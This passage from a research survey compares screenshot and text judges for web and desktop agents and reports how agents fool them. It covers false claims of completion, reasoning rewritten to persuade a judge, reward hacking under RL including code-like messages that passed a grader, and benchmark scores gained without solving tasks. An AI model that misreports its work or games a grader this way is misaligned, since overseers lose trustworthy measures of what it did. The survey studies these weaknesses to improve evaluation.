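Touch or force sensing would expose the 2017 illusion, because fingers that close on air meet no resistance. Google's gripper reading is a simpler check that treats fingers more than 1 cm apart as a sign of a successful grasp. Open fingers are also that far apart, so the check's reliability depends on who controls the hand. In the 2016 experiments, every attempt ended with a command to close the gripper, so an open hand couldn't pass. In *QT-Opt*, the policy opened and closed the gripper itself, so it could have earned a reward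 based on that reading alone by leaving the gripper open. Even a good force sensor can establish only that the hand holds something, which may be the wrong object.

A physical test can reveal what passive sensors can't, such as whether a lid is secure or a plug makes contact. But someone has to design a test for each task, and running it adds time to every run and can undo the robot's work. A fixed routine should run the test after the policy has stopped, so that the policy can't influence it.

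Object tracking is the closest substitute for a simulator's variables. A sensor on each drawer, or markers tracked by separate cameras, would record which drawer opened without anyone or anything having to judge images. But the tracker has to follow the right object. In the lid-and-pot experiment, the hand-written success rule used the position of the arm's end, with a tolerance of 2.5 to 3.5 cm. This was a fair proxy because the arm held the lid from the start, but a run in which the lid slipped out could still have passed.

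If the tracker's readings determine the reward, training can exploit the tracker's errors even when the policy never sees the readings. Hidden tracking is more useful as a score separate from the reward, as when Luo and colleagues used joint positions to expose the wrong-drawer runs. The tracking equipment, like any separate sensor, should also be out of the arm's reach.

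## Recorded runs: screenshot judges compared with human labels

Researchers can test a judge by comparing its verdicts on recorded runs with human labels, which avoids rerunning the agents. Most of these tests use agents that operate websites, phones or desktop computers, and the records usually include the agent's actions and written reasoning as well as screenshots. The text can include facts that the screenshots don't show, but part of it is the agent's own account of how well it did.

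### How three judges work

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple judge that later researchers adopted widely. A single prompt gives a vision-language model the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, but not the list of actions, and asks whether the agent completed the task. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard procedure as giving the judge the last 15 screenshots and averaging the results over three runs of the judge. The original WebVoyager agent could take at most 15 steps, so 15 screenshots covered nearly the whole run. If an agent takes 50 steps, the last 15 screenshots can miss most of its work.

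WebJudge came a year later, when several agents were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager's tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted those rates. They built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade six agents on it. The best agent succeeded 61% of the time. Easy tasks explained part of the difference, since a crude agent that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample from WebVoyager. The judge explained another part, so Xue and colleagues designed a new one:

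1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating for a restaurant search.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those at or above a threshold.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns a verdict.

WebJudge ignores the agent's reasoning and its final answer. Some agents don't supply them, and Xue and colleagues noticed that final answers often contained invented details that misled the judge. But ignoring the answer means WebJudge can't detect when an agent fails to report what it found. In a run that a different team collected, an agent found the right page of New York's transit website and extracted a list of neighbourhood maps, but never gave the list to the user.

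The Universal Verifier, which Microsoft researchers describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reads the actions, the screenshots and the final answer. It works in more stages:

1. A model writes criteria for success from the task alone, before it has any information about the run, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did.
2. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each one.
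3. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots and drops any criterion whose condition never arose, such as reporting a seat price when no flight exists.
4. It scores the criteria once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, which overrule the text if the two conflict.
5. It searches for side effects that nobody requested, such as a product added to the cart during a price comparison.
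6. It gives a score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Selecting screenshots for each criterion makes it less likely that evidence about one requirement is overlooked because of evidence about another. In one run, the Universal Verifier caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the page on its screen gave 2.8%. The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots, whereas WebVoyager uses a single prompt.

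### False positives on CUAVerifierBench

The Microsoft researchers compared the three judges on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators working through a company called Browserbase labelled the other 106, which came from Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge | Model it runs on | In-house: failures passed | In-house: successes missed | Browserbase: failures passed | Browserbase: successes missed |
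|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The paper's headline comparison gives false positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge, at least 22% for WebJudge and near zero for the Universal Verifier, but the two older judges used older models. On GPT-5.2, their in-house false positive rates fell to 10% and 7%, mostly because they became stricter, and they missed around half of the real successes. The Universal Verifier still agreed best with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 against 0.43 and 0.33. Its design therefore helps, but the headline comparison overstates how much.

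The "near zero" false positive rate comes from the same in-house runs that the researchers used to refine the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments, so it isn't an independent test result. Their figures imply that those runs include only about 59 failures. Even if the verifier had passed none of them, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

The Browserbase labels have a different weakness, because the annotators finalized them after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. Their first labels, given before they saw this information, are a fairer test. Measured against those, the verifier passed 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes. After reading its output, the annotators changed 34 of their judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of the changes were clearly right. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest used Porsche that met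 several conditions set the filters correctly, but chose a car when a cheaper one was still visible in the list. In other cases, the annotators may simply have deferred to a confident explanation.

The results also show that a judge's agreement rate on one set of runs can be a poor guide to its agreement rate on another. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in 2024, but 48% on the Browserbase runs. When the researchers regraded Fara-7B's runs on WebVoyager's own tasks, the success rate was 74.6% according to the original judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably between the two, since the Universal Verifier misses about a third of successes.

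### No judge above 70% precision

In April 2025, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with six experts' labels for 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. The same judge would have higher precision on runs by better agents.

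Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims as true. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge credited it with the purchase.

Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge scored them at 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing their order. It inflated the GPT-4o agent's rate by about 8 points and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's by about 19, so applying the same correction to both would not have restored the ranking.

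Experts can also disagree with each other. The Microsoft researchers examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled as successes and, using their own guidelines, judged 8 of them to be failures.

### OSReward: 27 judges on 1,019 runs

Most of the models in those tests are now old. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps on live websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. The agents used models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families.

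Three people independently labelled each run after reading all of its screenshots, actions and reasoning. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined each remaining run together and either settled its label or discarded it. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures. A guessed answer counted as a failure even if it was correct.

All 27 judges received the same prompt, with the last five screenshots and the text of every action and reasoning step. The table shows six of the judges.

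| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accuracy on the hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% |

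Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all the judges and about two to one among the strongest. The average judge accepted 23% of failures but rejected only 7% of successes, so the imbalance has little to do with failures being somewhat more common than successes in the collection. GPT-5.2 was an exception, and most of its errors were wrong rejections.

The most common error, about two-thirds of the total, was accepting a task that the agent hadn't finished. In one run, the agent never ran a required terminal command and no output appeared on the screen, but several judges accepted the agent's account. In another, a spreadsheet formula returned zero although the data it should have used was visibly not zero. In both cases the judges misread the screenshots, which contained enough evidence to reject the run.

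A majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge, because they tended to make the same mistakes. At least one of the judges gave the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but voting doesn't reveal which one was right. Letting a judge reason for longer added 2.8 points for a weak model and 0.4 for a strong one.

Price is another obstacle. A modest training run needs about 51,200 verdicts, which Sun and colleagues estimate would cost $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore trained a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that would cost about $68 for the same number of verdicts. Its training labels came from runs on which several strong judges agreed, and a second training stage focused on failures that look like successes.

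The judge is much less lenient than the model it started from. The share of failures it rejected rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. However, agreement among other judges can't correct an error they all make.

### How Sun and colleagues chose the hard subset

The hard subset contains 284 of the 1,019 runs. Sun and colleagues began with 373 candidates, mostly runs on which the three annotators had disagreed, and senior reviewers re-examined them all. The reviewers corrected 18 labels and returned 89 runs to the main collection, either because the disagreement hadn't come from real difficulty or because keeping the run would have upset the intended mix of platforms and outcomes. Sun and colleagues set the outcomes at 30% successes and 70% failures to expose lenient judges.

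A program that always answered "fail" would score about 70% on this subset, the same as the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus accepted 70% of the successes and rejected 70% of the failures, while the program would accept no successes. If successes and failures counted equally, Opus would score 70% and the program 50%. The average judge's plain accuracy on the subset was 52%, well below the program's.

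The researchers picked cases that people found confusing, so the subset's accuracy figures don't estimate how a judge would do on ordinary runs, and some of the remaining labels may be wrong. Outside the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were each right about 97% of the time. Nearly all of the difference between them came from the 284 hard runs. A developer who tests judges only on easy runs could conclude that a cheap one is as good as an expensive one.

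### A 20% success rate reported as 35%

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 97.5% of successes and rejected 80.3% of failures, for an overall accuracy of 87.7%. If a developer used it to grade 1,000 runs by an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time, it would accept 195 of the 200 successes and about 158 of the 800 failures. The measured success rate would be about 35%, and about 45% of the accepted runs would be failures.

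A more accurate judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. The table shows the same calculation for two judges, using their error rates first on all the OSReward runs and then on the hard subset.

| Judge, grading an agent that succeeds 20% of the time | Reported success rate | Accepted runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, typical runs | 27% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, typical runs | 35% | 45% |
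| Claude Opus 4.8, hard runs | 38% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard runs | 62% | 71% |

Correcting the reported success rate works only if the judge's error rates were measured on runs like the agent's. Suppose the agent's failures resemble the hard subset and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a 62% success rate. Correcting that figure with the error rates for typical runs gives 54%, still far above the true 20%. The developer would need to label a sample of this agent's runs to discover the mistake.

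### Which parts of the record decide the verdict

To find out what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time.

| Change to what the judge receives | Verdicts that flip | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all action and reasoning text | 22.7% | Falls 7.2 points |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the actions | 11.6% | Falls 1.8 points |
| Use different screenshots | 5–7% | Less than half a point |
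| Nothing, but run the judge again with some randomness | 6–9% | Little change |

Giving a judge different screenshots flipped no more verdicts than running the same judge again. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen had no consistent effect on accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, which would explain why they so often accept a confident claim of success.

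The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers removed all of the text but, when they changed the screenshots, always left at least the final one in place. If the final screenshot usually contains most of the visual evidence, swapping the others would make little difference even to a judge that examined the screen closely. The action text also contains facts that the screenshots may lack, such as a search phrase the agent typed twenty steps earlier, so some of the 22.7% reflects lost evidence rather than misplaced trust.

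The row for reasoning alone is more informative about trust. Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and flipped 11.6% of verdicts, so roughly 6.7% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a second run even with the reasoning left in. On ordinary runs, then, the agent's reasoning helps judges only slightly more often than it misleads them.

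### Rewriting only the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how judges respond when an agent's reasoning is written to persuade. The researchers took 800 recorded web runs and had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step. They left every action and screenshot unchanged, so any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the wording. The true outcomes came from benchmark annotations or from GPT-5 labels that the researchers had checked against human judgments.

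They tried five strategies. Two changed only the style of the reasoning, making it sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by claiming progress that hadn't happened, blaming the website for problems that hadn't occurred, or redefining the task so that partial work seemed sufficient.

In one run, a user wanted a hotel from 30 March and the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge identified the error when the original reasoning included only the agent's intention to select 30 March. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had selected the right date and the website had confirmed it, the judge passed the run, although the action it received still contained the wrong date.

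This combines an alteration with a misreading, since the judge still had the unaltered evidence. Invented progress was generally the most effective strategy, and sounding careful was the least. The table shows how much invented progress raised the false positive rate for four judges, and the effect of warning them in the prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Rise in false positive rate | Rise with a warning |
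|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |

GPT-4o's false positive rate nearly doubled, from about 29% to 56%. o4-mini's rate rose by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion, since it started at only about 6%. Good performance on the original runs didn't predict resistance to the rewriting.

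Giving the judge a list of key points, as WebJudge does, also helped some models, but less reliably than the warning. With either remedy, several judges' false positive rates still rose by more than 10 points. Trouble reading the screenshots doesn't fully explain the weakness, because invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions.

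The remedies also made judges reject more real successes. With the strongest warnings, the rewriting flipped 30–40% fewer verdicts, but recall fell by 10–20 points. Removing the reasoning altogether prevents it from persuading the judge, but this lowered recall by as much as 13 points for o4-mini.

That result can be consistent with OSReward, where removing the reasoning lowered overall accuracy by only 1.8 points. A stricter judge can lose recall while its accuracy barely changes, because it also catches more failures. The judges and runs also differed. Where false positives do the most harm, as in training, the OSReward result favours leaving the reasoning out and keeping the actions. Including the reasoning improves accuracy slightly, but that gain is much smaller than the loss if an agent learns to write persuasively.

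The rewriting was artificial, since a separate model did it after the runs had ended. In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers gave 50 web tasks to two live agents that were identical except that one was told to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. Their true success rates were nearly the same, but one judge overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9. All the judges in the paper date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may be harder to mislead, but the cases that misled judges in OSReward suggest that the weakness hasn't disappeared.

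### Failures that the labellers could not see

In most of these collections, the people who labelled the runs worked from the same kind of record as the judges. They usually saw more of it, because they could go through every screenshot, but they didn't open the files or query the databases afterwards. If an agent's note was never saved to disk and nothing on the screen showed this, the labeller and the judge both mark the run a success, and the judge's verdict counts as correct. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how often judges misread the record, and leave out errors that people and judges share.

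Suppose that 22 (5%) of OSReward's 440 labelled successes were really failures of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 would probably have accepted about 20 of them, since they look like successes, and its false positive rate would rise from 11% to 14%. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether the real number is 22, none or many more. To find out, a grader has to inspect the machine itself, as VeriCUA does.

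AgentRewardBench is a partial exception, because Lù and colleagues let their experts consult the websites when the screenshots weren't enough. Other researchers have compared judges with a benchmark's own checks, many of which read stored data. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave models only the final screenshot of each run. GPT-4o's verdicts matched 91% of the official ones on a macOS benchmark, but only 77% on OSWorld and 71% on a Windows benchmark.

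Sun and colleagues found a similar drop with judges that received the whole text record. The best judges agreed with human labels about 90% of the time but disagreed with the official checks on roughly a quarter of desktop runs. On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the check rejected. Either hidden failures or checks that wrongly reject good runs would produce this pattern. The two comparisons also used different tasks.

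The recordings are also limited as evidence about training, because the agents in them hadn't learned from the verdicts of the judges under test. Those judges had never rewarded them for false claims of success. Developers now use judges such as CUAJudge and OS-Themis as training rewards, which gives an agent thousands of chances to learn what a particular judge accepts.

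## Training runs: desktop agents rewarded by a screenshot judge

When a judge's verdicts become the training reward, the agent learns to produce more of whatever failures the judge wrongly passes, so the judge's error rate can rise even though the judge hasn't changed. This happened with the robot arm that Gumbsch and colleagues trained, which earned more and more reward without ever finishing its task.

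Developers of desktop and web agents take the same risk because they often have no other source of reward. *Weblica* (2026) describes a web agent trained on GPT-4o's verdicts because no program can check many of its tasks. GPT-4o received the task, the actions and the screenshots, and agreed with people 88% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that judges of recorded runs err mostly by accepting unfinished tasks, which is the kind of error that training reinforces.

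### What one false pass does to training

Several of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the others. For attempt *i* with reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, the size of the push is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation.

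Suppose the agent fails a hard task eight times and the judge wrongly passes one attempt. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrongly passed attempt gets a normalised reward of +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. Training then strongly favours whatever was different about that attempt. If instead one attempt succeeded and the judge missed it, all eight rewards are zero. The agent learns nothing from the task, but the wasted attempts do no other harm.

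*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that false positives damaged training more than missed successes did. For similar reasons, *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave up some recall to make its judge more precise.

### How the three judges work

The most informative comparison is in *SeekJudge*, where Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on rewards from three judges and, separately, on rewards from OSWorld's own check, which mostly reads files and settings.

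*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUAJudge, an extension of WebJudge. Like WebJudge, CUAJudge lists the key points of a task and selects the relevant screenshots. It also analyses what changed between the start and end of the run, and it must cite screenshots and actions as evidence for each key point.

OS-Themis divides grading among four roles, each played by a model. A Selector chooses milestones the run had to reach, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. A Verifier compares the screenshots before and after each milestone. A Reviewer looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and can send the work back. A Judge then passes or fails the run. In tests on recorded runs, adding the Reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

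Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to avoid a weakness they had measured in CUAJudge when it ran on a small model. They took 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to judge the outcome, and always included that screenshot. As they added more screenshots from the same run, CUAJudge became more lenient, with precision falling from 56% to 45% and recall rising slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't have this effect. An agent could in principle exploit the weakness by visiting more screens, but the researchers didn't test whether any agent did.

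SeekJudge therefore never reads more than two screenshots at once:

1. For each step, one role describes what changed on the screen, and another names the button or field that the agent clicked.
2. A third role reads this text timeline and asks questions about particular screenshots, for up to eight rounds. A fourth answers each question from one screenshot.
3. The third role scores the run from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, such as progress and the reliability of the evidence for success. It also assigns each step to one of nine classes.
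4. A small statistical model converts the dimension scores into a single score for the run, *S*.

The reward is *S* plus twice the average step score. A step scores +0.15 if it completes part of the task and −0.15 if it does lasting damage or falsely claims completion. Most other steps score close to zero.

### Two verdicts on every run

Wan and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of three groups of OSWorld tasks, involving the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Each of the 75 training steps covered eight tasks, with eight attempts at each.

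The judge that supplied the reward and OSWorld's check each graded every attempt. Both pass rates should rise if an agent really improves, but the judge's rises faster if the agent learns something that only the judge accepts. The table shows the changes in these rates for agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

| Source of the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in OSWorld's pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Its pass rate minus OSWorld's, start → end |
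|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 → +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 → +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 → −13.9 |

During training, the pass rate under OSWorld's check rose only about a sixth as much as the pass rate under CUAJudge. Before training, CUAJudge passed fewer runs than OSWorld's check did, so a developer who compared the two pass rates then would have had little reason to expect CUAJudge to be lenient.

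The last column is the share of runs that only the judge passed, minus the share that only the check passed. Its final value is +17.7, so at least 17.7% of runs at the end of training passed CUAJudge but failed OSWorld's check. Some of the 25-point rise could be harmless, if the agent's real successes became more likely to pass CUAJudge.

OS-Themis remained strict and had the smallest unconfirmed rise. But agents trained with it improved by only 5.0 points on OSWorld's check, about the same as those trained with CUAJudge. Training with a judge that is hard to exploit can still improve agents very little, perhaps because the judge fails to reward many of the successes they could learn from.

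### How far OSWorld's check can be trusted

The unconfirmed rise is an accurate measure of reward hacking only if OSWorld's check is accurate. If the check rejects valid results, real improvement looks like hacking. This is a serious possibility, because when Wan and colleagues had humans blindly re-check other recorded runs on which a judge and rule-based checks disagreed, the humans agreed with the judge more often.

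By a rough calculation, for SeekJudge's whole 13.7-point rise to be real, the check would have to miss 31% of the new successes. For OS-Themis's whole rise to be real, it would have to miss 37%. Errors that large are possible, so neither result is strong evidence of hacking. For CUAJudge, the check would have to miss 83% of the new successes, which is much harder to believe.

Errors in the other direction would hide hacking, because if an agent learned to fool both the judge and the check, both pass rates would rise together. The table's first row compares the check with itself, so its zero is automatic and doesn't show that an agent can't exploit the check.

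### Human judgments of CUAJudge during training

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that CUAJudge avoids shortcuts that an agent could exploit. They trained agents in six applications over three rounds and compared CUAJudge's verdicts with human judgments on 288 of the training runs. Precision was 98% in the first round, 89% in the second and 96% in the third, and overall agreement was 93.7%.

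The agents also improved on the benchmarks' own checks. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on Impress tasks rose from 27.0% to 39.2% after it trained on that program. CUAJudge can therefore be a useful reward under some conditions.

The supply of tasks may be an important difference. Xue and colleagues generated 256 new tasks per application for each round. Wan and colleagues had only 12 to 24 training tasks in each group, so each task came up about 25 to 50 times, with eight attempts each time. Their agents therefore had hundreds of chances to learn what CUAJudge would accept on each task.

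When Xue and colleagues kept training an agent on the first round's Impress tasks, its success rate on the test tasks fell from 34.2% after 75 steps to 32.6% after 225. With new tasks in each round, the rate rose to 40.7%. They attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning the agent learned habits specific to the training tasks. Learning to exploit the judge on those tasks could produce the same decline.

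The two studies also used different references, human judgments in one and OSWorld's check in the other. The model behind the judge may have differed too. Xue and colleagues ran CUAJudge on GPT-5-mini, but Wan and colleagues don't state which model they used for it in training. A weaker model would probably be easier to exploit.

### Better than training on OSWorld's own check

The SeekJudge study also has a result that favours judges. Wan and colleagues tested every agent on tasks it hadn't trained on and scored the attempts with OSWorld's check. They ran the full comparison with two base models, which gives six settings.

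| Source of the reward | Held-out tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Held-out tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B | Held-out tasks, average | Training tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's check | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 51% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 44% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 42% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% | 30% |

Agents trained on SeekJudge's reward scored 3.3 points higher on average than those trained on OSWorld's check, and did better in five of the six settings. This is surprising because OSWorld's check also scored the test, so any quirks in it should have favoured the agents trained on it.

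Overfitting could explain part of the result. The agents trained on the check did best on the training tasks but lost their lead on new ones. With so few tasks and so many repetitions, an agent can learn the details of each task instead of a general skill.

SeekJudge's finer scores may also have helped. If all eight attempts at a task fail OSWorld's check, they all get zero and the agent learns nothing, whereas SeekJudge can still reward the attempt that got furthest. On held-out Impress tasks, UI-TARS succeeded 30.4% of the time when trained with OSWorld's check, 35.9% with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge, and 38.8% with the full version, so the finer scores don't explain the whole gain. OSWorld's check may also sometimes penalise good runs during training, which would teach an agent to avoid methods that work.

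SeekJudge was also calibrated against OSWorld's check. Before training, Wan and colleagues collected about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents, labelled them with the check, and used them to fit the statistical model that produces *S*. CUAJudge and OS-Themis were not calibrated this way. The calibration brought SeekJudge's scores closer to the check's verdicts, which could have improved its reward and reduced its unconfirmed rise.

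A repeat of one training run without this calibration, again with UI-TARS on Impress tasks, reached a 36.5% success rate on held-out tasks, still about 6 points above the agent trained on the check. However, this was where SeekJudge already had its largest lead. The replacement model had also learned partly from a collection of recorded runs that includes OSWorld runs labelled by OSWorld's check, so the test didn't completely remove the check's influence.

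The 3.3-point lead is about 2.9 times its standard error, which Wan and colleagues estimated from three pairs of repeated runs. That estimate accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. There were only 58 held-out tasks, 12 of them in the operating-system group, where one task changes the group's rate by about 8 points. The reported rates are averages of tests at five stages of training. Agents trained on OSWorld's check improved steadily across those stages, so longer training might have changed which agents scored higher.

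### Code-like text that overwhelmed a judge

A case from Gaia2, the simulated phone benchmark, shows what an agent learned to do, which pass rates alone don't reveal. The judge in that case read text rather than screenshots.

Froger and colleagues used Gaia2's grader as a training reward. The grader normally compares the agent's changes with an expected list, which leaves little room for exploitation. But in the search tasks, the only expected change is a message with the answer. Any message counts as the right kind of action, so the verdict depends on whether a language model rates the text as equivalent to the reference answer.

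The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex text that looked like code. In one run, it had to find the contact who appeared most often in the user's calendar. Its message began like a normal answer, then turned into a long series of nested conditions and counters. The agent never named a contact, but the judge passed the answer.

This was a misreading, because the judge had the whole message. Few ordinary agents would write such a message, so a test set made from their runs might never reveal the weakness.

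Froger and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a check on the style of the message in every task. They report that this prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no rates. A style check catches strange text, but not necessarily a well-written false answer.

### Unanimous votes and corrected rewards

Yang and colleagues designed ZeroGUI's judge to avoid false positives. It receives every screenshot but none of the agent's written responses, which may contain false claims of success. The system queries the judge several times and can require a unanimous vote before it gives a reward.

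Voting removes only the errors that vary from one query to the next. If a judge passes 20% of failed runs, and half of those fool it every time, no number of votes can bring the false positive rate below 10%. Training also favours the runs that fool the judge every time, because they earn the reward reliably.

ZeroGUI raised OSWorld success rates by a relative 14% for UI-TARS-7B and 63% for Aguvis-7B. These figures cover the whole system, including its automatically generated tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of voting. In a second stage, the agent also practises on the test tasks themselves, using the judge's rewards.

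Li and colleagues compared ZeroGUI's reward with OS-Themis on AndroidWorld. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 47.6% and reached 51.7% with ZeroGUI's reward and 54.7% with OS-Themis. But in their tests on recorded runs, they gave ZeroGUI's judge only the last two screenshots. If they did the same in training, the comparison may understate what ZeroGUI can do.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) correct the reward for the judge's errors instead of fixing the judge. Their judge reads only the final screenshot, and they treat its mistakes as random noise. Across three desktop benchmarks, agents trained on corrected rewards had success rates 5.1 points higher on average than agents trained on the judge's raw verdicts, and 12.6 points higher than untrained agents.

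A simple correction of this kind replaces the verdict *v*, which is 1 or 0, with (*v* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), where *r* is the judge's recall and *f* its false positive rate. On average, a success then earns 1 and a failure earns 0, provided every failure has the same chance of passing. With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time earns an average of 0.40. But a trick that never completes the task and passes the judge 70% of the time earns an average of 0.71, so training still favours the trick.

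### Judges retrained on the agent's own runs

Another approach is to update the judge as the agent changes. *WebRL* (2024) describes a training system for web agents that creates new tasks from failed attempts and uses a trained reward model to decide whether each attempt succeeded. According to Hu and colleagues, the system trains this reward model on runs from the current agent, so that its training data includes the kinds of behaviour it has to judge.

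*WebRL* reports that the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.8% to 42.4% and that of GLM-4-9B from 6.1% to 43%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4-Turbo. The new tasks and a modified learning method also contributed to these gains, so the figures don't show how much the updated reward model helped.

Retraining the judge can correct a learned exploit only if the new labels are right. If the old judge labels the new runs, it passes the same false successes, and the new judge learns to pass them too. A person or a reliable state-grounded check therefore has to label at least some of the runs. Labeling also has to continue as the agent changes, whereas SeekJudge's calibration used only runs from before training. Hu and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time.

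### No documented case of an altered display

None of these studies describes a computer-use agent that changed the display itself to satisfy a judge, and a brief search of the research literature found no other such run. Li and colleagues mention the risk that an agent could discover "adversarial visual states", meaning screens that exploit a judge's weaknesses, but do not report observing any. The GPT-5.5 agent that replaced a web page's contents with program code was apparently looking for a way around broken buttons.

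The training studies are therefore evidence of learned misreadings, not of alteration. The Gaia2 messages are the clearest example. The CUAJudge evidence is less specific because Wan and colleagues report pass rates without describing the runs behind the 25-point rise. Some of those runs may have exploited blind spots instead.

The lack of documented alterations is weak evidence that agents won't learn to make them. Each agent in the SeekJudge study made only about 4,800 training attempts, with at most 15 actions in each, so a very rare alteration might never have occurred. Ordinary false passes were probably far more common, so training could reinforce them more often.

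## Audits of checks that read files, databases and web pages

The SeekJudge comparison measured a judge's mistakes against OSWorld's own check. The verdicts of such checks depend on how well they are coded and on who else can write to the machine. Audits have found serious problems with both.

### High scores without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported building an automated agent to score well on eight benchmarks without doing any of their tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives its scores as 100% or very close to it on six of them (including WebArena), about 98% on a seventh and 73% on OSWorld.

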